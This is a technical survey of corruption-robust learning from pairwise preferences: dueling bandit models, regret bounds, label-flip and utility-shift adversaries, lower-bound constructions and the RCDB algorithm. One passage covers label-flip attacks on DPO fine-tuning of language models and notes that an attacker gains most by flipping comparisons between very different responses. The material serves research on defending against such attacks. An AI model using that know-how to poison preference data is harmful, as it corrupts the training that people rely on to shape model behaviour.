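# Corruption-robust learning from pairwise human preference comparisons: regret bounds and the cost of unknown corruption

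## Learning from comparisons one round at a time

Corruption-robust learning from pairwise comparisons is the area of machine learning theory that studies how well a learner can find out what a person prefers by repeatedly asking which of two options is better. Some of the answers may be corrupted, meaning wrong in ways that are not random. The standard model is the dueling bandit, an online learning problem in which the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one wins. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines has to choose between playing the best one so far and trying the others. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced the model in 2009 for search engines, where a click can show that a user liked one result more than another but not by how much. Recommender systems and the fine-tuning of language models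 also use comparisons, since people find it easier to compare two things than to score them.

Even with honest answers the learner loses something while it searches. That loss is the baseline for measuring the cost of corruption.

### The protocol

For example, a writing assistant might draft short letters for one user. In each round t, from 1 to T, it shows the user two drafts, a and b, and the user keeps one. The assistant learns only which draft the user kept, not how good it was or whether the choice was close.

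To connect these answers with quality, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, follow Yue and Joachims and give every option a utility u(a), its hidden value to the user. A link function σ then turns a difference of utilities into a probability of winning:

P(the user picks a over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)).

The link function rises with the difference, equals ½ at zero, and satisfies σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so the order of the drafts doesn't matter. The most common choice is the logistic link, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) mainly uses the linear link, σ(x) = (1 + x)/2, which gives a valid probability only for differences between −1 and 1. A draft that is better by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time under the logistic link and 75% of the time under the linear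 one.

*Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) gives a natural interpretation of σ. If the user forms a noisy impression of each draft and keeps the one that seems better, σ is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. The model therefore already includes random mistakes, so a user who occasionally keeps the worse draft because of this noise is not corrupting the feedback.

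How much the learner can learn from an answer depends on the slope of σ. Here κ is the smallest slope over the utility differences that can occur, though many papers use the letter for the reciprocal. The linear link has slope ½ everywhere. The logistic link has slope ¼ at zero, and its slope shrinks roughly like e^(−|x|) as the difference x grows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, explain that if one draft is excellent and the other hopeless, the user picks the excellent one almost every time, so the assistant cannot tell from the answers whether the gap is large or enormous. For the logistic link with utilities between −5 and 5, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, put 1/κ above 22,000.

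### What the options can look like

In the simplest case there are K separate options with no known relation between them, such as K fixed letter templates. The problem can be described without utilities, by a table that gives the probability of each option beating each other option. The natural target is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other with probability above ½. A Condorcet winner may not exist. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) points out that pairwise preferences can run in a cycle, as when the short template beats the formal one, the formal one beats the friendly one, and the friendly one beats the short one. Such cycles cannot occur if preferences come from utilities, and if one option has the highest utility, it is the Condorcet winner.

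With many drafts, a table of K(K − 1)/2 probabilities is too large to learn. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, describe each option by d numerical features (length, formality and so on) and assume that utility is linear in them, u(a) = θ·x(a), where x(a) lists the features and θ is an unknown vector of d weights. The assistant can then learn something about all drafts from every comparison, including drafts it has never shown, and the set of drafts on offer may change from round to round.

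The options may also form a continuous range, such as all settings of d dials that control the style of a letter. The usual assumption is that utility is concave, meaning that the setting halfway between two others is worth at least the average of the two. Strong concavity also requires curvature, so that for some fixed m > 0, every setting a is worth less than the best setting a* by at least (m/2)‖a − a*‖². For example, u(a) = θ·a − ½‖a‖² is highest at a = θ and drops by exactly half the squared distance from θ. Linear utility is concave but has no curvature, so results for strongly concave utility do not cover it.

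### Regret

Regret is the total shortfall over T rounds of the options shown, compared with always showing the best one. Write u* for the utility of the best option. Utility regret charges a round in which the learner shows a and b with

(u* − u(a)) + (u* − u(b)).

Dueling regret measures the same shortfall in probabilities:

σ(u* − u(a)) + σ(u* − u(b)) − 1.

Each σ term is the probability that the best option would have beaten the one shown. The best option beats itself with probability ½, so a round in which the learner shows it twice has regret ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. For separate options without utilities, the probability that the Condorcet winner beats a replaces σ(u* − u(a)). Some papers add the two shortfalls and others average them, which changes regret by a factor of two but does not affect its rate.

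Suppose the assistant has three drafts, A, B and C, with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. Four rounds might go as follows, with logistic values rounded to three decimal places.

| Round | Drafts shown | Utility regret | Dueling regret, logistic link | Dueling regret, linear link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | 1.5 | 0.354 | 0.75 |
| 2 | A and C | 1.0 | 0.231 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A and B | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.25 |
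| 4 | A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 0.707 | 1.50 |

In round 2, the logistic figure is σ(0) + σ(1) − 1 = 0.500 + 0.731 − 1 = 0.231. It doesn't depend on the user's answer, so showing C adds regret even if the user keeps A. Weak regret, a more lenient measure, counts only the better of the two drafts and would be zero in this round. In round 4, showing A twice adds no regret, but the answer is then a fair coin flip, as Ailon and colleagues observe, and the assistant learns nothing from it. To learn, it has to show two different drafts, and at least one of them is not the best unless they tie.

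The two kinds of regret agree up to constants whenever the slope of σ has bounds on both sides. If the slope lies between κ and L, then σ(x) − ½ lies between κx and Lx for every x ≥ 0 in the range. Put x = u* − u(a), do the same for b, and add up the rounds:

κ × utility regret ≤ dueling regret ≤ L × utility regret.

Kumagai proves this for a broad class of link functions. In the example, the differences go up to 1, where the logistic slope is 0.197, so the dueling regret must lie between 0.197 × 3 = 0.59 and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and it does. Under the linear link, the ratio of dueling regret to utility regret is exactly ½. If κ is tiny, though, the two regrets can differ by a large factor, because dueling regret can never exceed 1 per round, while utility regret keeps growing as the drafts get worse.

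### How to read a regret bound

Regret bounds describe how regret grows with T and leave out constants. For large enough T, a regret of O(√T) is at most some constant times √T, and a regret of Ω(√T) is at least some constant times √T. The tilde in Õ(√T) means that logarithmic factors such as log T are also left out.

Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round, which is regret divided by T, goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. An assistant that never learns has linear regret. Among sublinear rates, the exponent matters a good deal. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 31,600, so the average loss per round is 0.001 at the first rate and about 0.03 at the second, ignoring constants.

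An upper bound limits one algorithm's regret on every problem in a given class. A lower bound is meant to show that no better design could help, so it must apply to every possible algorithm. It cannot hold on every problem, because an assistant that always shows A twice has zero regret whenever A is best. A lower bound therefore states that for every algorithm, there is some problem in the class on which its regret is at least a given size.

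An example with two drafts shows where √T comes from. Suppose their utilities differ by δ and the assistant does not know which is better. The better draft wins each comparison with probability above 1/2 by an amount proportional to δ, so detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/δ² comparisons. If δ is a small constant times 1/√T, the assistant still cannot tell with any confidence which draft is better after T rounds. Showing both drafts adds δ to the regret whichever is better; showing one draft twice adds 0 if it is the better one and 2δ if it is the worse. Averaged over the two possibilities, every choice adds δ per round, so the total regret over T rounds is on the order of √T.

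### The rates without corruption

Regret can grow much more slowly than √T when the best option wins by a clear margin. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report algorithms with regret of order K·log T/Δ when the best option beats each of its K − 1 rivals with probability at least ½ + Δ and the probabilities fit a ranking of the options. This rate arises because about log T/Δ² comparisons are enough to rule out a rival with near certainty, and each comparison adds about Δ to the regret. The √T rates apply to the worst case, in which Δ may shrink as T grows.

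For linear utility the benchmark is d√T. Saha and Gopalan reach it, up to logarithms, with an algorithm that keeps every draft that could still be the best and compares the two whose difference the data pin down least. With only K drafts per round a more elaborate algorithm of theirs achieves √(dT log K), close to their lower bound of √(dT). For infinitely many options the lower bound rises to d√T, a result that *Squeeze All* (2022) recounts for learners who see a noisy value of each option they try. An argument of Kumagai's carries it over to duels. Anyone holding two noisy values can work out which is larger, so T comparisons never contain more information than 2T values. (The argument needs a link function that matches the noise.)

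The early bounds for linear utility also include a factor of 1/κ, which could dominate the bound under a logistic link with a wide range of utilities. In 2026, Ben Yahmed and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each removed this factor from the leading term by accounting for the flatness of σ when choosing which pair to compare. The remaining dependence on κ is in terms that grow more slowly with T.

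The benchmark is the same for strongly concave utility. Kumagai proved an upper bound of order d√(T log T) when the utility is also smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. He also proved that for every algorithm there is a utility function on which its final choice falls short of the best option by at least 0.004 × d/√(2T), once T is large compared with d². Over T rounds, this gives a regret of order d√T. The two bounds match in T up to a factor of √(log T), but the match in d is less certain because the constant in the upper bound depends on the shape of the option set and often grows with d. *Continuum-armed Bandit Optimization with Batch Pairwise Comparison Oracles* (2025) gives a bound of order d² + d√T, up to logarithms, for comparisons made in batches.

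General concave utility is harder. Yue and Joachims obtained the classical T^(3/4) regret bound in 2009 with a gradient method, which uses the answers to estimate which direction increases utility. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, found a similar gap in the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the optimum. With a link function that is not flat at zero, their algorithm needs about 1/ε² comparisons for smooth, strongly concave utility and about 1/ε⁴ without the strong concavity. The 1/ε⁴ rate corresponds to an error of about T^(−1/4) after T comparisons, which would add up to about T^(3/4) if it held in every round.

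Recent work has improved the classical rate, but only for smooth utilities. Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, prove a T^(3/4) rate for general concave utility, even when the utility function changes from round to round. The rate improves to about T^(2/3) if the utility is also smooth, and to about √T if it is both smooth and strongly concave. No lower bound in this literature shows that regret for general concave utility must grow faster than √T, and there is some reason to think it need not. Lu and colleagues note that learners who see values instead of comparisons already achieve about √T, and Ailon and colleagues showed that such rates carry over to duels under the linear link. Ailon and colleagues' method draws one draft from those shown in an earlier stretch of rounds and lets an ordinary bandit algorithm pick the other, with a win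 counting as the algorithm's reward. Under a linear link, the chance of winning is the utility, halved and shifted. For a fixed concave utility and a linear link, the two results together should give about √T. Under the logistic link, the best known rates remain T^(2/3) for smooth utilities and T^(3/4) without smoothness.

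## What can be corrupted, by whom, and how it is counted

All of these rates assume that every answer comes from the link function, whose random mistakes do not count as corruption. Corruption is anything else that comes between the user's true preferences and the answer the learner records. Cheng and colleagues separate the two by cause. The noise in σ remains even when people know how good each option is, while corruption comes from mistaken views of their quality, which experience can reduce or remove. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, instead attribute corruption to malicious users who fake clicks and reviews to mislead a recommender system.

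### Random flips and chosen flips

The boundary between noise and corruption is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose a faulty button in the writing assistant reverses each answer with probability p, where p is below ½ and the faults are independent of everything else. The number of reversed answers is then about pT, so it grows as fast as the number of rounds. The damage is mild all the same. If draft A beats draft B with probability q, the recorded answer favors A with probability

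(1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = ½ + (1 − 2p)(q − ½).

If each answer is flipped independently with probability p < ½, every margin over ½ shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2p, and keeps its sign, so the best draft still beats all the others. The assistant needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many comparisons to find it, which is 2.8 times as many at p = 0.2 and 25 times as many at p = 0.4. Its regret can still grow at the same rate in T. One could also say that nothing is corrupted and the user has a flatter link function, p + (1 − 2p)σ(x), which has all the properties a link function needs.

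This problem arises in fine-tuning language models when annotators make mistakes. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. It assumes that the learner knows the flip probability ε, and aims for a model whose shortfall from the best one goes to zero as the data grow. The correction, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it, multiplies the training loss under the recorded label by 1 − ε, subtracts ε times the loss under the opposite label, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. Averaging over the random flips cancels the terms for the wrong label and leaves the loss under the correct one. At ε = ½ the divisor is zero, and the labels are fair coin flips that contain no information.

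The outcome is very different if someone chooses which answers to reverse. Agarwal and colleagues describe an adversary for two options, the better of which wins with probability ½ + Δ. Whenever the better option wins, the adversary reverses the result with probability 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ), and it leaves the losses alone. The better option then appears to win with probability

(½ + Δ) × (1 − 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ)) = ½ − Δ,

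which is exactly what the learner would see if the two options had traded places. Take Δ = 0.1 and 1,000 comparisons between A and B, of which A wins about 600. The adversary reverses a third of those wins, about 200 answers, and A appears to win only 400 times. Random flips with p = 0.2 also reverse about 200 answers, yet A still wins about 560 times. A hundred chosen flips would be enough to make the two drafts look equally good.

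An adversary can do lasting harm with far fewer flips if the learner commits early. Agarwal and colleagues constructed attacks on four standard dueling bandit algorithms in which on the order of log T flips cause regret of order T, even with only two options and a fixed margin between them. An algorithm that drops an option after a short run of bad results may never try the best option again.

Flips also differ in their effect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) contrasts random annotation errors with flips that an attacker picks to steer a model toward a chosen target. In the class of models the paper analyzes, reversing one comparison changes its contribution to the training gradient in proportion to the difference between the two responses' features. Reversing a choice between nearly identical responses has almost no effect,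 so an attacker with a limited number of flips has more effect by using them on pairs that differ a lot.

The corruption budget C, the total corruption over all T rounds, measures harm only in the worst case. If answers are flipped at random with probability p, C is about pT. A regret bound with a term proportional to C still holds but is uninformative, since no algorithm's regret grows faster than T. Simulations with random flips, however, don't test the worst case. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) tests its algorithm by flipping 20% and then 40% of the answers at random, a much milder condition than the one its theorem covers.

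### Label flips and utility shifts

A label flip changes the recorded outcome of one comparison. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024), an adversary sees the user's true answer and either passes it on or reverses it. C is the number of reversals.

A utility shift acts earlier, on the user's judgment. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, the user picks a over b with probability

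σ(u(a) − u(b) + c),

where c is the shift in that round, and C is the sum of the absolute values |c| over all rounds. Their main case is ρ-imperfect feedback, in which the shifts shrink as the user gains experience. A budget of 100 flips and a budget of 100 units of utility are different quantities, although papers use the same letter for both.

A shift of size c in the perceived utility difference changes the winning probability by at most c/4, because the slope of the logistic link never exceeds ¼. For example, if drafts A and B have utilities 1 and 0.5, A wins with probability 0.622. A shift of −1 changes the perceived difference from 0.5 to −0.5 and lowers A's winning probability to 0.378. The drop is 0.245, just under the limit of 0.25.

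An adversary who sees the true answer can produce the same effect by flipping it. To lower A's winning probability from q to q′, it reverses each win of A with probability (q − q′)/q, which takes q − q′ flips per round on average. In the example, it reverses 39% of A's wins, or 0.245 flips per round on average. Imitating shifts that add up to C units of utility takes at most C/4 flips on average, but the actual number varies from run to run, so a fixed flip budget needs some slack. The learner cannot distinguish these flips from the utility shifts, and its expected regret is the same under both. An algorithm that withstands flips by such an adversary therefore also withstands utility shifts under the logistic link, provided the options and utilities are of the kind it was built for. With a different link function, the ¼ becomes that function's steepest slope, which is ½ for the linear link.

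The imitation depends on the adversary seeing each answer before deciding whether to reverse it. Reversing answers blindly has no effect on an evenly matched pair, because both answers remain equally likely. In the example, a blind adversary would have to reverse every answer to bring A down to 0.378, about four times as many reversals as an adversary who sees the answers first.

Shifts cannot reproduce flips in the same way. Under the logistic link, an evenly matched pair needs a shift of 4.6 before one side wins 99% of the time and 6.9 before it wins 99.9% of the time. No finite shift makes the outcome certain, as a single flip does. Under the linear link, however, a shift of 1 settles an even match. Cheng and colleagues note that shifts cannot reproduce flips in a 2024 version of their paper and conclude that the two models "are not comparable". That conclusion is too strong for the logistic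 link, because a bounded amount of flipping can still reproduce shifts. It does hold for the available algorithms, since the flip-robust ones they compare with handle separate options or linear utility, while their own setting has a continuous range of options and a concave utility of unknown form. Reproducing shifts with flips gives an algorithm for that setting only if a flip-robust one exists there.

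### What the adversary knows

A strong adversary acts after seeing which pair the learner chose, while a weak adversary has to commit before that choice is known. The terms come from bandit problems in which the learner tries one option at a time and sees a noisy value for it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) uses such a problem to show why the order of moves matters. Many algorithms try doubtful options only rarely and at random. If the learner tries an option with probability 0.01, it multiplies the value it sees by 100 so that its estimate is right on average. A strong adversary can wait for the rare rounds in which the learner tries that option and corrupt only those, and each unit of corruption then moves the estimate by 100 units. A weak adversary doesn't know when those rounds will be, so it has to spread its corruption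 over all the rounds and wastes most of it on rounds in which the learner tries something else.

The adversary in Agarwal and colleagues' model is weak only because it must decide which outcomes to reverse before the learner picks a pair. It has unlimited computing power, remembers everything that has happened and sees how every possible comparison would turn out in the current round. Di and colleagues object that this timing is unrealistic, since someone who tampers with an answer usually knows which two options it is about. Their own adversary sees both the pair and the true answer. Cheng and colleagues' adversary is in between, because its shift may depend on the pair but comes before the user's random choice, so it cannot react to the answer. A weak adversary better describes errors planned in advance, such as votes from fake accounts with standing instructions to vote against one product.

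The distinction disappears if the learner's algorithm is deterministic, because an adversary who knows the algorithm and its past data can work out the next pair and corrupt only that one. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) prove in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that, for linear utility, no deterministic algorithm can benefit from facing a weak adversary.

### Three ways to count

Even for a single type of corruption, the total depends on how it is counted. The simplest rule counts the rounds in which the learner received a corrupted answer. Another adds up the size of the corruption on the pairs the learner chose. A third adds up each round's largest corruption on any pair, whether or not the learner chose that pair. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced this third rule for separate options with observed values, and gave click fraud, fake reviews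 and spam as examples of corruption.

Suppose the assistant shows the same pairs of drafts A, B and C as in the regret example, and the user's view of each pair is off by the amounts below.

| Round | Drafts shown | Shift for A–B | Shift for A–C | Shift for B–C | Corrupted round | On the chosen pair | Largest over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
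| 2 | A and C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | A and A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | | 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The same four rounds have a total corruption of 3, 1.3 or 2.3, depending on how it is counted. Counting corrupted rounds gives a tiny shift the same weight as a huge one, so it is a poor measure for ρ-imperfect feedback, where the user may be slightly wrong in every round. The count could then reach T while the sum of the shifts grows only like T^ρ.

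Every label flip has size 1, so if all corruption consists of flips, the number of corrupted rounds equals the total corruption on the chosen pairs, as Di and colleagues note. If every nonzero entry in the table were a flip, both totals would be 3 and the sum of the maxima would be 4. Agarwal and colleagues instead add up the flips on all pairs, which gives 6. Their regret bound depends only on the flips that involve the best option, of which there are 4 here if A is best. Flips between two inferior options do not affect it.

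Liu and colleagues explain that counting rules and types of adversary are two descriptions of the same thing. A strong adversary, who decides after seeing the pair, is equivalent to one who plans in advance what to do for each pair and then carries out the plan for the pair that comes up. Only the corruption on the chosen pair is counted. A weak adversary has to set a level of corruption for the round without knowing the pair, so the maximum over all pairs is counted. Liu and colleagues argue this for learners who observe values, but the argument also works for pairs. It also shows how close the models of Agarwal and colleagues and Di and colleagues are. Both adversaries can make the same plan for every pair, but the whole plan is counted in one model and only the entry used is counted in the other.

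The counts can differ greatly. If an adversary reverses every answer about one pair, and a randomizing learner shows that pair in 1% of 1,000 rounds, the total corruption is about 10 when counted on the chosen pairs and 1,000 under the maximum rule. Two regret bounds with the same dependence on C can therefore give quite different guarantees.

### Why regret uses the true preferences

All of these papers measure regret against the true preferences or values, so corruption changes the feedback the learner sees but not how good the options are. For example, if fraudulent clicks make a clumsy draft look popular, showing it to a user still adds to the regret.

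The alternative is corrupted regret, which uses the winning probabilities after corruption. Suppose the learner again faces Agarwal and colleagues' adversary with Δ = 0.1 and shows B twice in every round, although A is better. Saha and Gaillard average the shortfalls of the two options shown, so the true regret is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per round. After the flips, A appears to beat B only 40% of the time. The corrupted regret is therefore 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 per round, and the learner appears to do better than if it always showed the best draft. The difference of 0.2 equals the average number of flips per round on the pair A–B.

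Saha and Gaillard show that true regret exceeds corrupted regret by at most C, if C counts the flips on pairs that include the best option. This helps explain why two published bounds seem to contradict each other. The corruption term in Saha and Gaillard's bound is proportional to C, while a bound by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin for ordinary bandits has a term that grows only like √C and looks better when C is large. Saha and Gaillard point out that the √C bound is for corrupted regret. Converting it to a bound on true regret adds C.

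Corrupted regret is awkward to define when the adversary is strong. The adversary decides only whether and how to corrupt the comparison of the pair it sees, so the best option's performance in that round may be undefined unless one also specifies what the adversary would have done with the other pairs.

If the user's taste has really changed, the "shift" is not an error, and the corrupted preferences are the right standard for the learner to follow. Cheng and colleagues rule this out by assuming a fixed utility function and treating every departure from it as a misperception. The comparisons alone cannot show whether this assumption is correct, because a user who misjudges a draft and a user who has come to like it give the same answers.

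### The models side by side

The table below classifies the main papers by these distinctions, including two not yet discussed. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays and Adversarial Corruptions* (Oh, 2026) extends the label-flip model to answers that arrive late and to features that the learner sees only after showing the options, such as how warm a delivered meal was. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that observe values, and gives one algorithm for known C and another, called agnostic, for unknown C. The last four rows cover observed values instead of comparisons.

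| Work | What the adversary changes | Type of adversary | Options | Does the learner know C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Labels | Weak, but sees all outcomes in advance | K separate options with a Condorcet winner | No |
| Saha and Gaillard | Labels | Weak, since flips on pairs not shown also count | K separate options with a Condorcet winner | No |
| Di and colleagues | Labels | Strong, and sees the true answer | Linear utility, options may change each round | Yes, with an extension to unknown C |
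| Oh | Labels | Strong | K options per round with linear utility | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 version | Utilities | Strong | Continuous range, concave or strongly concave utility | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2025 version | Utilities, by amounts that shrink over time | Strong | Continuous range, strongly concave utility | Yes, through ρ |
| *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* | Observed values | Weak | K separate options | No |
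| Bogunovic and colleagues | Observed values | Strong | Linear utility | Yes in one variant, no in the other |
| Liu and colleagues | Observed values | Both types | Linear utility | Yes in the main results |
| Di and Gu | Observed values | Strong | K options, linear utility that may change each round | Yes |

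## The cost of corruption when the budget is known

Several of these algorithms take the corruption budget C as an input. Knowing C helps, but corruption still adds about C to the learner's regret in the worst case. This can be proved with an example that has only two drafts.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the writing assistant is in one of two worlds. Draft A beats draft B with probability ½ + Δ in the first world and ½ − Δ in the second, so B is the better draft in the second. The assistant isn't told which world it is in, but the adversary knows and reverses just enough of the better draft's wins to make every duel a fair coin flip.

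As in the imitation of utility shifts, the average number of flips per duel equals the drop in the winning probability. Lowering that probability from ½ + Δ to ½ therefore takes an average of Δ flips per duel, so a budget of C lasts for about C/Δ duels. When the assistant shows the same draft twice, both answers are already equally likely, so the adversary needs no flips.

While the budget lasts, the assistant sees the same stream of coin flips in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. As in the earlier example that led to √T, whatever it chooses, its dueling regret averaged over the two worlds grows by Δ per round. After C/Δ rounds the average is C, so the regret is at least C in at least one of the worlds.

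If Δ = 0.1, the better draft wins 60% of honest comparisons. The adversary reverses one in six of those wins, or one answer in ten, so a budget of C = 1,000 lasts about 10,000 rounds. Over those rounds the assistant's regret averages 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total. With honest answers, a few hundred comparisons would have been enough to identify the better draft. The number of flips has a standard deviation of about 30, so the adversary may use up its budget early. If it plans for 9,000 rounds instead, it almost never needs more than 1,000 flips, and the average regret is still about 900.

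This proof holds even if the assistant knows C. If it knows that C is 1,000, that Δ is 0.1 and exactly how the adversary works, it can calculate that honest answers will return after about 10,000 rounds. Until then, it must still choose what to show, and it has no basis for that choice.

The size of the gap between the drafts doesn't affect the total loss either, as long as T is at least C/Δ. With Δ = 0.01 the adversary can hide which draft is better for 100,000 rounds, but the assistant loses a tenth as much in each round. Measured in utility, however, the loss is larger when the link function is flat. If the winning probability changes by κ per unit of utility, a margin of Δ corresponds to a utility gap of Δ/κ, so the loss over the same C/Δ rounds is C/κ.

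*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar lower bound on regret for a learner that compares each of its choices with a fixed reference. One of two options beats the reference with probability ½ + Δ and the other with probability ½, but corruption makes every recorded answer a fair coin flip, so the learner cannot tell which option is better. Δ is the budget divided by the number of rounds, so the budget is enough to hide the difference in every round, and the learner's regret averages half the budget.

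### Why the loss grows with the number of features

With d features and a strong adversary, the floor is higher by a factor of d. Di and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, prove that for every algorithm there is a problem with linear utility on which the utility regret is at least of order

(d√T + dC)/κ.

The theorem holds for any d, C and κ, provided that T is at least dC and at least 4d²/25.

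The d√T part of the lower bound holds even without corruption. The construction gives each of the d weights in θ the same small size and an unknown sign. The learner may show any option whose feature vector has length at most 1, so it has to divide its effort among learning the d signs. If the link function has slope 1, the regret is at least d√T/40, which is 250 for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds.

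For the dC part, Di and colleagues use d options, each with its own feature, and d possible worlds. In world i, option i has utility ¼ and all the others have utility 0. The link function is σ(x) = ½ + x, so option i beats any rival 75% of the time, while a duel between two of the others is a fair coin flip. The adversary replaces the answer to each duel between option i and a rival with a fair coin flip, stopping after C replacements. Until then, every answer is a fair coin flip in every world.

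The learner can use up the adversary's budget only by showing the good option, which it can't identify in advance. In the first dC/4 rounds it shows dC/2 options, counting repeats, so at most d/2 different options can have appeared C times. If the good option is among the rest, the learner has no information about it and has shown pairs of worthless options in nearly all of those rounds, adding ½ to the regret each time. With d = 100 and C = 100, for example, at least 50 options have appeared fewer than 100 times after 2,500 rounds. If one of them is the good option, more than 2,400 of those rounds add ½ each, and the regret exceeds 1,200, which is twelve times the budget. The factor d arises because the learner has to show an option about C times before it can rule it out, and there are d options to go through.

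The argument also depends on the adversary seeing the pair before it decides whether to corrupt the outcome, because it can then save its budget for duels that involve the good option. A weak adversary's budget also counts the corruption it plans for pairs the learner doesn't show, so it would run out after about C rounds regardless of the number of options. Accordingly, the corruption term in Saha and Gaillard's bound for weak adversaries is C, with no factor for the number of options.

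To bring in κ, Di and colleagues replace the link σ(x) with the flatter σ(κx) and make all features 1/κ times as long. The two changes cancel in the winning probabilities, so the learner sees the same answers, but every utility gap, and therefore the regret, is 1/κ times as large. The corruption term can be the same without these larger utility gaps. If the good option keeps its utility of ¼ and only the link becomes flatter, its margin over a rival shrinks to κ/4. The adversary can hide that margin with an average of κ/4 flips per duel, so the budget lasts for 4C/κ duels per option and the loss is again of order dC/κ, provided the run is long enough.

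### How RCDB limits the damage

In the same paper, Di and colleagues present the robust contextual dueling bandit (RCDB) algorithm. When C is known, its regret is with high probability at most of order (d√T + dC)/κ, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound in d, T, C and κ.

RCDB limits how far any one answer can move its estimate, rather than trying to identify the reversed answers. A single reversed answer can't be identified reliably, because it looks just like a case where the worse draft wins by chance. Answers can move the estimate most when the learner is very uncertain about the pair being compared, so the algorithm needs a measure of that uncertainty.

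Write z = x(a) − x(b) for the difference between the features of the two options in a duel. RCDB keeps a d × d matrix

V = λI + κ Σ w z zᵀ,

where the sum covers all past duels, w is the weight of each duel, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty of a pair is √(zᵀV⁻¹z). With a single feature and n past duels at z = 1 and full weight, this is 1/√(λ + κn), which shrinks like 1/√n, as a standard error does. With several features, it depends on the direction of z. An assistant that has often compared short letters with long ones, but seldom formal letters with casual ones, has low uncertainty about length and high uncertainty about formality.

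Each round then has four steps.

1. RCDB estimates θ by weighted maximum likelihood. It solves λθ + Σ w(σ(θ·z) − o)z = 0, where o is 1 if the recorded winner is a and 0 if it is b. The solution balances the predicted winning probabilities against the recorded answers, and the weights determine how much each duel counts.
2. It allows for an error of up to β in this estimate. The radius β measures distance through the matrix V, so the estimate may be further off in directions that the learner has explored less.
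3. It shows the pair with the largest value of θ·x(a) + θ·x(b) + β × uncertainty, using the estimated θ. The first two terms favor options that seem good, and the last favors pairs whose comparison would be informative.
4. It gives the duel the weight w = min(1, h/uncertainty), where h is a fixed threshold. Pairs with uncertainty below h get full weight, and the others get less. The weight doesn't depend on the answer, so the adversary cannot raise it by choosing when to flip.

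The confidence radius in step 2 is

β = √λ·B + hC + √(d·log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ).

B is an upper limit on the length of θ, and δ is the probability that the true θ ever falls outside the radius. The three terms account for the pull of λ toward zero, corruption and random noise. The corruption term follows from the weights. Reversing an answer changes the sum in step 1 by wz. On the scale of β, this change has size w × uncertainty, which is at most h, so C reversed answers can shift the estimate by at most hC.

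Di and colleagues show that, with this rule for choosing pairs, the regret of a round is at most 2β times the uncertainty of the pair shown. It remains to add up the uncertainties. Each duel lowers the uncertainty of later duels in a similar direction, so the sum of κw × uncertainty² over the whole run is at most about d, up to a logarithm. For the rounds with full weight, the uncertainties themselves then add up to at most about √(dT/κ). In the discounted rounds w equals h/uncertainty, so the uncertainty equals w × uncertainty²/h, and the total is at most about d/(κh). Up to constants and logarithms,

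regret ≤ β × (√(dT/κ) + d/(κh)).

RCDB sets the threshold to h = √d/(C√κ). The corruption term hC is then √(d/κ), the same size as the noise term, so β is about √(d/κ) for any C. The resulting bound has a term d√T/κ from the rounds with full weight and a term dC/κ from the discounted rounds. A larger threshold would give β a term that grows with C, which the bound would multiply by √T. A smaller threshold would make the algorithm discount more honest answers than it needs to, and d/(κh) would grow.

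The first duels are heavily discounted. With d = 10, C = 100, κ = ½ and λ = 1, the threshold is about 0.045. The first duel between two drafts whose features differ by a vector of length 1 has uncertainty 1, so it gets a weight of 0.045. If the assistant keeps comparing drafts along that same direction, it takes about 1,900 duels before a new one counts in full. This weighting limits the effect of an adversary who reverses the first answers, but it discounts honest first answers just as much.

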